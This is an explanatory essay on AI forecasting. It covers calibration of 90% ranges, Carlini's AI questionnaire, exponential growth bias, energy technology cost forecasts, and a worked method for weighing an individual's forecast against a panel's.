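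Suppose Jonas gave 90% ranges for 20 unrelated quantities, and 13 of the ranges (65%) contained the answer. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 400 attempts, so Jonas's ranges are almost certainly too narrow. Luck matters much more with fewer forecasts. The table shows how well a simple pass mark separates people whose 90% ranges contain the answer 90% of the time from people whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time.

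| Settled forecasts | Hits needed to pass | Calibrated people who fail | 60% people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 5% |
| 40 | 32 | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Twenty forecasts are enough to detect large overconfidence if a rate of about 5% is acceptable for both false alarms and misses. Detecting smaller overconfidence takes far more data. For example, distinguishing a true rate of 90% from one of 80% with the same reliability takes roughly 130 forecasts.

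These figures assume that a hit on one question says nothing about a hit on another, which is rarely true of AI forecasts. If the hits have a correlation of r, then n forecasts are worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, 20 forecasts provide about as much evidence as four independent ones. The 69 settled questions that Prieto (2023) analyzed in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* would be equivalent to fewer than five, and adding more questions could never raise the total above five. A long list of settled AI predictions may therefore provide very little evidence about a forecaster's calibration. Questions on unrelated subjects would help, provided the forecaster is about equally overconfident on all of them.

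The hit count is also uninformative without the stated confidence level. Todd's three hits in five would be normal for 50% ranges but poor for 90% ranges.

Someone who knows nothing can still get a hit rate of exactly 90% by answering "between zero and infinity" nine times and giving an absurd range the tenth time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) compares two estimates of a house price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range is right, but many buyers would still have found the narrow one more useful. A fair comparison between forecasters has to consider how wide their ranges are as well as how often those ranges contain the true value.

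### Carlini's ranges

Researchers can sometimes detect overconfidence before anyone knows the answers. In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), a questionnaire of about 30 questions on AI in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions that asked readers for a probability, and the rest asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

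One question was what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a recognized programming contest. Anyone unsure could have answered 0% to 100%. Carlini (2025) reports in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that people instead gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of the ranges could be right, whatever the result.

Suppose ten people estimate the same figure. Four say 30–50%, four say 80–95%, one says 96–99% and one says 0–100%. Five of them are right if the true figure is 40% or 90%, but only one is right if it is 60%. No outcome can make more than five of them right. For any group, the highest possible hit rate is the largest share of ranges that contain the same value.

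A single question with a ceiling of 50% doesn't prove that the group is overconfident, because calibrated people miss one question in ten and many of them could miss the same one. But the group's average hit rate over all the questions can't exceed the average of the ceilings. If the ceilings on a long questionnaire average 60%, the group's 90% ranges are too narrow whatever happens. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, which is much stronger evidence than the programming example alone.

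The same reasoning applies to probabilities. On one of Carlini's questions, most people were very confident either that something would happen or that it wouldn't. If half of a group says 95% and the other half says 5%, we know in advance that half of the group gave only a 5% chance to whatever ends up happening, though we don't know which half.

Extreme forecasts sometimes came with wide ranges. Carlini noticed that people who thought training a single AI model might cost tens of billions of dollars tended to give much wider ranges than people who were sure no model would cost more than a billion. This is partly because a range that stops at a billion dollars can't span tens of billions, but the people with the more dramatic view still left more room for error.

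In February 2025, it was too early for Carlini to grade the answers, but some ranges already looked likely to be wrong. A few people had capped their range for the programming contest below 50%, although OpenAI's o1 model could probably have beaten half the entrants in some contests when they answered. Its successor, o3, then reached the top 1% on the programming site Codeforces, though it had not yet entered a live contest. Carlini also expected ranges for the price of using AI to be wrong if they left out $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text), because DeepSeek's v3 model cost about that and was nearly as good as the leading models. People also estimated how many theorems AI would be the first to prove. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, so ranges that stopped at a handful are very probably wrong.

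All of these people expected too little progress, but forecasts that fail early are a biased sample. A record score or a count of theorems can only rise, so a range that is too low fails as soon as the figure passes its top, while one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Once all the forecasts are scored, the results may show more excessive optimism than these examples do.

A similar exercise with known answers suggests what full grading might find. Messy Matters' *Yes, You Are (Maybe) Overconfident* describes a quiz that asked the blog's readers for ten 90% ranges each. The ranges contained the truth 41% of the time. Paid online workers who took the same quiz averaged 3.5 out of ten.

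### Why the ranges are too narrow

Low hit rates like these are common. Moore and Healy summarize decades of experiments in which people's 90% ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. In three experiments reported in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) found that people realize how little they know but don't know how to widen their ranges to reflect it.

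Soll and colleagues asked people about everyday quantities such as the commute of a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia. The answer is uncertain because commutes differ from one worker to another and because the person answering doesn't know exactly how they differ. Census data show the real spread of commutes, so the researchers could separate these two sources of uncertainty. People's forecasts were about as spread out as the real commutes, but they should have been more spread out, because someone who is unsure whether the typical commute is 20 or 40 minutes has to allow for both.

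The same mistake with a new technology could produce a hit rate near 50%. Suppose Katya thinks that a technology is 12 years away, and that ordinary delays and lucky breaks could shift its arrival by a standard deviation of 4 years. She also knows that her figure of 12 may be wrong, with a standard deviation of 8 years. Her total uncertainty is:

√(4² + 8²) ≈ 8.9 years

A 90% range should then extend about 15 years on either side of her estimate. The early end falls before today, so a realistic curve would have a longer tail of late dates. If she includes only the delays and lucky breaks, her 90% range will extend less than 7 years each way and contain the true date about 54% of the time.

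Part of people's overconfidence comes from how they are asked. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes Soll and Klayman's 2004 finding that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave its two ends separately. To give the ends separately, they named one value they were 90% sure was too low and another they were 90% sure was too high. Logically, the two methods should produce the same range. A blog post that Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote cites a study in which the single ranges contained the correct answer 39% of the time, compared with 57% for ranges whose ends were chosen separately. Asking for the ends separately removed 18 of the 41 percentage points by which the single ranges fell short of 80%.

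Other formats also help. Soll and colleagues had people divide 100% among a set of intervals, which earlier research had found to be better calibrated than asking for one range. In another procedure, experts give a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess before saying how confident they are in the range. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a hit rate of 68.1% for 80% ranges obtained this way. Giving a single range, such as "2028 to 2035" in an interview, is one of the least reliable methods. When comparing an individual with a panel, it is therefore worth checking whether both gave their ranges in the same format.

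### Expertise, training and feedback

Experts' ranges are closer to the true value than other people's, but they don't contain it much more often. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same 40 questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half and inexperienced on the other.

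On questions that asked for percentages, the experts' 90% ranges contained the correct answer 44% of the time, compared with 41% for the novices. The experts' ranges were centered closer to the correct answers, which should have raised their hit rate considerably, but they were also narrower, which offset nearly all of that advantage. On questions about quantities, such as the number of students, the experts did slightly better than the novices, at 43% against 36%.

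McKenzie and colleagues asked a further 136 students to guess the results. The students overestimated the experts, guessing that their ranges would contain the true value 75% of the time, but were quite accurate about novices, guessing 48%. A reader may well be right to trust an AI researcher's median more than a journalist's, but trusting the researcher's range more is harder to justify.

Practice doesn't reliably correct overconfidence either. Since 1968, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected economic predictions from people who forecast for a living and regularly learn how they did. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), researchers examined 16,559 of these forecasts and found that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. When they claimed to be 100% sure, they were right about two-thirds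 of the time.

The New York Fed compared the uncertainty stated in the same survey with the errors that followed. The two roughly matched for forecasts of less than a year, but not for longer ones. According to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024), forecasters underestimate how much conditions can change over a longer period. Someone's good calibration over a few months is therefore not a reliable basis for judging their range for 2050. We don't know whether overconfidence keeps growing over decades, because the economists' forecasts extend only a couple of years.

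There is some evidence that training reduces overconfidence. In 1982 Tomassini and colleagues gave professional auditors detailed instruction in expressing uncertainty about account balances, and let them revise their answers. The auditors' 98% ranges contained the true balance 93% of the time, which is far better than usual. McKenzie and colleagues point out that there was no comparison group, so the result might be due to the training, the chance to revise or the auditors' experience. Training that works for account balances may also do little to improve forecasts about a technology that nobody has built.

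### How averaging hides overconfidence

A panel can look well calibrated even if all its members are badly overconfident. Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive in any of the ten five-year periods between 2026 and 2075. Ten panelists each choose a different period, give it 90%, and divide the remaining 10% equally among the other nine. Their average forecast gives every period 10%, which is correct. But each panelist was 90% sure, and only one will have chosen the right period.

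If all ten instead assign 90% to the period from 2046 to 2050, the average does too, and the panel is as overconfident as its members. Averaging removed the error in the other case only because the panelists were wrong in different directions.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Disagreement widens the panel's curve, which offsets some of the members' overconfidence and can even make the average underconfident. But if nearly everyone expects slow progress, adding people who disagree about how slow will widen the curve without extending it far enough toward early dates, as happened with LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath.

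Carlini's method also finds overconfidence only when people's ranges are far apart. If everyone had said that AI would beat 30–50% of the contestants, the highest possible hit rate would have been 100%, even though the actual rate could have been zero. Testing whether a panel's members are overconfident requires scoring their individual ranges against what happened, because errors that every member made may not be visible in the aggregate.

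### A result given less than 4%

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also missed badly. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even their model's most aggressive forecast, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. When they published the model's forecasts in August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that better modeling and evidence had made the team "somewhat more confident".

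If forecasters are calibrated, events they give a 4% chance should happen about once in every 25 such forecasts. Suppose that for overconfident forecasters, these events happen 20% of the time. Such an event is then five times as likely to happen if the team is overconfident as if it is calibrated, so seeing one happen should move a reader from 50% to 83% confidence that the team is overconfident.

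That judgment is too harsh if the reader heard about the forecast only because it failed. A model like this makes many predictions, and each can be too high or too low. With ten independent predictions and a 4% chance of a surprise at each end, even a perfectly calibrated model has a 57% chance of at least one surprise. For the overconfident forecasters, that chance is over 99%. Learning of at least one surprise therefore favors overconfidence by less than 2 to 1, and the undecided reader should be only about 64% sure of overconfidence.

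The result may also be less surprising than it looks. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible for Anthropic's overall pace, which would put the speedup from AI between about 1.2 and 2.4 if AI's share stayed at 80%. A figure near the bottom of that range might not have been unlikely under the model. The 4% also came from a model, and people can use a model while believing that it leaves things out. The team publishes separate forecasts that take everything into account, and those are the right ones to use for judging its members' own confidence.

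The team had earlier erred in the other direction, by expecting AI to progress too quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the team's scenario. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on a test of software repairs by the middle of that year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Missing in both directions looks more like a result of ranges that are too narrow than of always expecting too little, but the scenario described a single course of events without ranges, and two misses are too few to establish a pattern.

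The team's current forecast, a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, comes from the same model with the same input ranges, restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7. The date therefore depends on how the model behaves in a situation that had a very low probability in the model. If the surprise happened because the input ranges were too narrow, the new arrival curve is probably too narrow as well and should extend both earlier and later.

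## Testing for neglect of long-run progress

The simplest version of the hypothesis that people neglect long-run progress is that they expect a technology to improve every year by the same amount as it did recently, when the improvement actually compounds. Forecasters who do this should predict that technologies will arrive later than they do, whereas overconfidence should produce misses in both directions.

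Suppose a device's performance doubled last year, from 1 to 2, and will keep doubling every year. A forecaster who expects it to rise by 1 a year predicts 3 for next year, but the true figure will be 4. After five years the forecast is 7 and the true figure is 64, and after ten years they are 12 and 2,048. The forecaster's dates can also be far off. If the device becomes useful at a performance of 64, that will happen in five years, but this forecaster expects it to take 62.

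The errors should therefore grow with the forecast horizon and with the speed of progress. If technologies fall short of people's forecasts as often as they exceed them, that is evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis also can't explain errors that people still make when they explicitly compound a growth rate.

### Experiments on exponential growth

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) gave 128 psychology students short series of numbers to continue, with 20 seconds for each. One series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Four steps later the series reaches about 8,100, but the formula that fits the students' answers gives about 440. A straight line through the last two numbers would give 520, which is slightly closer to the correct value.

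Showing students more points on the same curve made their answers worse. The formula gives about 320 for seven numbers between 3 and 148, and about 780 for only three. Students who saw three numbers were no more sensitive to the growth rate, but the big jumps between numbers seem to have given them a general sense that the answer would be large.

The same paper summarizes a 1975 experiment in which Wagenaar and Sagaria measured the size of the error. People multiplied by a constant factor at each step, but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. For something that doubles every year, a fifth of the exponent means growth of about 15% a year. A forecaster who made this error would expect a fourfold improvement over ten years instead of a thousandfold one, and would expect the thousandfold improvement to take 50 years.

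The error also grows with the speed of growth, as the hypothesis requires. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how far a disease would spread. One group saw the growth as a daily percentage and the other as a doubling time:

| Description of growth | Median estimate | True value | Share of people biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
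| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

When growth was given as a percentage, the median estimate was 39% of the true value for slow growth and 1.5% for fast growth. Giving it as a doubling time removed the median error for slow growth and much of it for fast growth. Logarithmic charts can also reduce the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated an epidemic most when they saw it late in its course on an ordinary scale, while predictions from a logarithmic scale were close to the target.

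People make a similar mistake about growth they have just lived through. In March 2020, participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, as they would if they assumed cases had grown linearly.

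Evidence from household finance is broader but less direct. A national US survey in 1983 asked people what they would pay in total for $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly installments, and then what interest rate those payments implied. Someone who answers $1,200 is paying about 35% a year, not 20%, because the debt shrinks every month. Stango and Zinman found in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* that when the payments implied a rate of 50%, the typical person guessed about 30 percentage points too low. More than 99% of the errors were underestimates. However, many people named a rate close to credit card rates at the time, so they may have been remembering those rates instead of calculating an answer.

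Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, attribute both this error and the underestimation of investment returns to exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat exponential growth as a straight line when judging it by intuition. The bias varies a lot between people. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, estimated that about a third of a representative US sample ignored compounding completely.

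AI researchers should do better than these participants, since they work with logarithmic charts and talk about doubling times. But they may still have the bias, because *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* cites studies that found it even among people with advanced education in mathematics. The bigger problem in applying the experiments to technology is that Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that growth would continue. A forecaster has to judge whether it will, and someone who gives a low number may understand compounding but expect growth to stop.

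### FrontierMath and log-odds extrapolation

The best AI score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% a year later and 94% by September 2026. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who assumed that scores would keep rising at the first year's rate of 38 percentage points a year would have predicted about 69% for September 2026.

Because a score can't exceed 100%, the natural way to extrapolate it is in log-odds, where equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. The odds of a correct answer rose from 1 to 49 to 2 to 3, or about 33-fold. Nine more months at that pace would multiply them by 33^0.75, or about 14. The odds would then be roughly 9 to 1, which corresponds to a score of 90%, four points below the actual result.

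This success depends on the choice of starting score. OpenAI's o3 reached 24% in December 2024, soon after the 2% figure, and a forecaster could reasonably have started from there:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Straight-line forecast | Log-odds forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 90% | 94% |
| 24% | 52% | 54% | 94% |

Starting from 24%, both methods miss by at least 40 percentage points, because the odds of a correct answer only doubled in 2025 but rose more than 23-fold in the next nine months. Thinking in log-odds would therefore hardly have helped a forecaster who expected the 2025 pace to continue.

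This complicates Todd's explanation of the forecast of 32% for the end of 2026. Todd says the mistake came partly from not seeing that a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%. Todd's comparison is nearly right for low scores, since the log-odds step from 2% to 4% would raise 10% to about 18%. It fails for high scores, because doubling 60% would give an impossible 120%, while the same log-odds step gives 75%.

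But 32% is only eight points above the score o3 had already reached two years before the forecast's deadline. Even someone extrapolating linearly would have to expect very slow progress to forecast 32%. Todd's other explanations fit better, namely doubt that the faster trend would last and too little weight on the chance that progress would speed up further. Todd reports correcting the mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterward.

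The AI Digest survey shows the same difference between neglecting compounding and underestimating its rate. Forecasters who, according to Epoch AI, expected revenue to double or triple in a year allowed for compounding but underestimated the rate, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, some expected a score near 90% because benchmark scores often approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb steeply. That pattern did not hold here. The result was 81%, and Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall.

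LEAP's experts come closer to the predicted pattern. In spring 2026, AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, but their median date for eight hours was 2030, which implies about two and a half to three years for each later doubling. Medians from two questions needn't be consistent, particularly when one asks for a value and the other for a year, and some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. Still, we would expect this pattern from people who follow the trend for a few months and then stop compounding it.

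### Forecasts of energy costs

Energy technologies allow a test outside AI, but the hypothesis has to change because a straight line is more optimistic than compounding when costs are falling. If a battery's price drops from $100 to $80 in a year, a straight line reaches zero four years later, while a steady fall of 20% a year reaches $33. People who literally extended straight lines would forecast costs that were too low. If experts forecast costs that are too high, they must be expecting progress to slow down.

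*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies against the actual costs. Some forecasts were experts' probabilities for future costs, and the others came from four simple models that used only data from before the forecast date. Each model applied either Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, or a generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

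For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost. The models came closer than the experts, and their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often. The experts' medians were too pessimistic, and their ranges were too narrow to allow for it. Wright's law also gave the best forecasts of the six such laws that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested on the costs of 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*.

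Neglect of compounding could explain why the experts did worse than the models, but not why the models were also too pessimistic, since the models compound past progress. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector and made costs fall faster than before. The six technologies shared those causes, so five misses in the same direction are much weaker evidence than five independent misses would be. The forecasts also extended at most ten years ahead, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes, so they can't show whether the error keeps growing over several decades.

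Longer-range forecasts have needed large corrections, though. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what experts had predicted in a similar survey in 2015. Costs had fallen far more in those five years than the earlier group expected.

*Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies of solar power, wind power and batteries. Most of the costs projected for 2050 were close to what buyers were already paying. For large solar plants in the United States, the projected cost for 2050 was 30% above the current one. Most of the solar projections fell for a few years, then declined little after 2030. Some of the scenarios are deliberately conservative rather than best guesses, but that doesn't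 explain why so few continued the historical trend.

*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together put the price of battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024, 26 years early. The paper recommends extending two past trends instead: costs fell 28% with each doubling of total production, and production grew 60% a year. Extending them gives a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

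Even that forecast can't be a pure extrapolation, because if both trends continued to 2050, a kilowatt-hour of battery would cost about 30 cents, far less than its materials. The price would reach $27 after only four more doublings of total production, which would take about six years at the past rate. Anyone who extrapolates a trend over 25 years has to decide when it will slow, and that decision can affect the forecast more than the trend itself does.

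Experts may also have seen the trend but been reluctant to forecast that it would continue. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that much in a decade. If fear of ridicule is the main reason for cautious forecasts, experts should forecast faster progress anonymously than under their own names.

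### Technologies that disappointed

The people who underestimated AI in XPT overestimated two climate technologies. One was green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, and the other was direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their median forecasts for 2024 with the results:

| Quantity | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
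|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the experts expected, and the amount of carbon captured was a sixtieth of their forecast. A general human tendency to underestimate progress can't explain these errors, because the experts overestimated it. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI and in both climate technologies, and their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for the other two. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they are generally optimistic about the technologies they study.

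One reason for the difference is that compound improvement depends on more than time. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows, so a technology that few people buy may hardly improve over many years. More production doesn't always lower costs, either. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of the equipment that makes hydrogen from water, points out that nuclear reactors have become more expensive worldwide as countries built more of them. Meng and colleagues' models likewise gave lower costs for 2030 than the experts did for technologies built from many small, similar units, but higher costs for less modular ones. A forecaster who extrapolates past trends will therefore sometimes be more pessimistic than the experts.

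Early forecasts of AI were also far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Computers did improve exponentially over those twenty years, but Simon underestimated how much improvement the milestone required. A forecaster who makes this mistake will get the date wrong even with the correct growth rate.

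AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that predictions of human-level AI were probably too early by decades, and attributed about two decades of the error to the optimism of people who choose to work on AI. Older and newer predictions also gave fairly similar date ranges, which is weak evidence that forecasters weren't learning much from events. AI Impacts made this assessment before AI systems started to pass milestones ahead of schedule. Until then, the field's long history of disappointment was a sensible reason for panelists to be cautious, but it has since become a worse guide.

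### Other reasons for a low long-range probability

A panelist who gives a technology a 10% chance by 2060 may have considered compounding and still think 10% is right, possibly because they believe in a barrier. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly because there might have been a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. A forecaster who neglects compounding should be too low on test scores as well as on the final milestone, whereas one who believes in a barrier could forecast the scores well and doubt only the milestone. The second forecaster should also change their mind sharply if AI gets past the barrier. Todd was too low on both scores and the milestone, so neglect of compounding and belief in a barrier probably each played a part.

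Expected wars, disasters or bans can also lower a forecast, but only by a limited amount. Suppose someone is sure that AGI would arrive by 2060 if nothing interfered, and sees a 0.5% chance each year of an event that would permanently stop its development. Their probability for 2060 should still be about 84%. To bring it down to 10%, the yearly risk would have to be about 6.5%, which few people would accept if they saw it written down. A regulation that only delayed AI would lower forecasts for 2100 less than those for 2040. The direct test is to ask the same person for a second forecast that assumes no such interruption.

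A strict definition can have a much larger effect. ESPAI's median answer of 10% for full automation within 50 years refers to every occupation, so a respondent might give a low probability because they doubt the last few jobs will be automated, even if they expect machines to do nearly all work by then. Asking when AI could do half of all occupations, and then 90%, would show whether the person expects slow progress overall or difficulty only with the last few occupations.

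Superforecasters may have learned caution from the questions that earned them the title. Over a few months, most dramatic events don't happen, so people who predict little change get good scores. This habit leads to errors if they treat thirty years as only slightly longer than one. A steady 3% chance per year adds up to about 60% over thirty years, so someone who gives 3% for next year and 10% for the next thirty needs a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall.

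The XPT's superforecasters did not neglect long-run progress toward AGI. Their medians of 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100 imply that, if AGI has not already arrived, its yearly chance of arriving is about 0.1% before 2030, 1.1% over the next two decades and 2.3% after 2050. Caution learned from short-range questions is a natural explanation for the 1%. Neglect of compounding could also have contributed by making a nearby milestone look distant, but the forecasters clearly expected AI to change a great deal in the long run.

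### Whether individuals and panels share the error

If most people underestimate compounding, most panels will too, and taking the median won't correct an error that most members share. The mean is somewhat more accurate because it includes the few people who compound correctly. Suppose the true value is 1,000,000, and 90 people answer 15,000 while ten answer correctly. The median is 15,000 and the mean is 113,500, which is still just over a ninth of the true value.

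Individuals whose forecasts become well known are more likely than typical panelists to have spent months on the question and to have written down a growth rate, as the AI Futures Project does in its models, instead of relying on intuition. They are also more likely to be optimists. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that volunteered public predictions of human-level AI gave dates up to a decade earlier than survey answers for reasons unrelated to better judgment. A public forecast ten years earlier than a panel's could therefore come from a better grasp of compounding, from the selection of optimists, or from both.

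Judging by Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, individuals seem to share much of the error. The AI Futures Project wrote down a growth rate and has still missed in both directions. But other people can compare an explicit rate with the record and argue about when it will change, which they can't do when a panelist gives only a date.

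## Deciding how much weight to give each forecast

Someone who knows why two forecasts differ may still need a single probability to act on. Seven steps lead from the two forecasts to one figure:

1. Align the questions, so that both probabilities concern the same milestone, deadline and conditions.
2. Find the individual's percentile among the panelists.
3. Correct the panel's figure for news since the panelists answered.
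4. Ask what evidence the individual has that the panelists lack.
5. Discount for anything the individual gains by exaggerating.
6. Set the weights, using both forecasters' results on comparable questions that have settled.
7. Combine the two probabilities.

Suppose that in December 2026 Lena, who follows AI research closely, gives a 50% chance that AI will outperform experts at nearly all work before 2028, while a panel's median answer implies about 5%. Her figure is the middle of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave for AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The panel's 5% and the other details of the case are invented for illustration.

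### Making the two probabilities comparable

Lena's headline figure was actually 60%, but it assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. She sees a 20% chance of a slowdown, and a 10% chance that AI would meet the deadline anyway. Her overall probability is therefore:

0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 10% = 50%

We'll assume that the panel's 5% is an unconditional forecast of the same milestone. If it were instead the probability that most panelists would recognize such AI by that date, their probability that it will exist by then would be somewhat higher.

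Lena's 50% is ten times the panel's median, but how unusual that makes her depends on how many panelists gave similar forecasts. If 15 of 100 panelists gave 50% or more, she is near the 85th percentile, and the panelists already disagree with each other in the same way she disagrees with the median. If only one of them did, she is near the 99th, and she either knows something that almost all of them don't or has made a mistake that almost all of them avoided.

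We learn less from a very high percentile if the forecaster became known for bold forecasts. It also helps to find the forecaster's percentile on several questions. We'll suppose Lena is at the 85th percentile on this milestone. If she is near the 85th on every question about AI, she probably just expects faster progress in general. If she is near the middle on test scores and high only on this milestone, she disagrees with the panel about what the scores imply.

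The panelists answered in May, and Lena's forecasts give a rough idea of how much the news since then matters. She gave 20% in May and gives 50% now, so the news has multiplied her odds by four, from 1 to 4 to even. If the same news would move the panelists half as far on a log-odds scale, it would double their odds from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, raising their forecast from 5% to just under 10%. The "half" is a guess, and asking some of the panelists again would give a better estimate.

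Private evidence calls for a similar correction. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a weather forecaster who gives a 5% chance of rain without knowing that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should neither adopt the 5% nor ignore it. If you trust the forecaster's judgment, you should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after learning about the clouds:

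P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here P stands for your probabilities, P′ for the advisor's, H for the claim, and X for the information that only you have.

Lena has read only public material, so the panel's figure stays at 10%. If she had seen unpublished results from an AI company, we would ask what her forecast would be without them. If she would otherwise say 30%, the results would have multiplied her odds by about 2.3. The same factor would raise the panel's 10% to about 21%, provided she had judged the strength of the results correctly.

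Her incentives don't change anything either. She works at a university, sells nothing related to AI, and gave the same 50% in an anonymous survey. If her anonymous answer had been 40%, we would use that instead. If we knew only that she had a motive to exaggerate, we should give her forecast less weight rather than guess a lower number for her.

### Setting the weights and combining

We can treat the weight on Lena's forecast as the probability that she has the better picture of AI progress. Equal weights are a natural starting point, but we heard about her because her forecast was bold, so we might start with odds of 1 to 2 against her. Suppose that she and the panel had both forecast two earlier questions about AI. She gave the outcomes 60% and 70%, while the panel gave them 40% and 50%. The ratio is:

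(0.60 × 0.70) ÷ (0.40 × 0.50) = 2.1

This roughly doubles the odds in her favor, which makes them about even. This assumes that the two outcomes were unrelated.

The table shows the combined forecast for different weights, with and without the correction for the panel's age:

| Weight on Lena | Panel at 5%, averaging probabilities | Panel at 5%, averaging log-odds | Panel at 10%, averaging probabilities | Panel at 10%, averaging log-odds |
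|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 27.5% | 19% | 30% | 25% |
| 75% | 39% | 32% | 40% | 37% |

Raising the weight on Lena's forecast from 25% to 75% increases the combined forecast by at least 20 percentage points under either method, while switching methods changes it by at most nine. So in this case, we should spend more effort on choosing the weights than on choosing the method.

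Averaging probabilities is appropriate when two forecasts rest on incompatible views of the world, but if both are imperfect readings of the same evidence, it is appropriate to average their log-odds. Suppose Lena expects AI to speed up its own development, while most panelists expect progress outside AI research to stall for lack of data.

Lena and the panel disagree mainly about which picture is right, so we average their probabilities and get 30%. This makes the odds about eight times the panel's published odds and less than half of Lena's. The estimate is not accurate to the nearest percentage point, since a reasonable change in the weights could give 20% or 40%.

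### Whether Lena should defer to the panel

The 30% is for a reader with no forecast of their own. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in Lena's position should also move toward the panel. They mostly discuss disagreements between peers. In *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Matheson defines peers as people who are equally well placed to judge a question, and so equally likely to be right about it.

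Elga defends the equal weight view. Suppose that before thinking a question through, you would have said that you and a friend were equally likely to be right if you disagreed. On this view, you should still think so when you do disagree, however convincing you find your own reasoning.

The main argument for this concerns track records. If two friends disagree about the winner of each of 100 horse races, and one is 70% confident of being right each time, that friend should expect to have been right about 70 times and be almost certain of having been right in most of the races, without checking any results. Elga considers this absurd, because merely disagreeing with someone can't show that you are the better judge.

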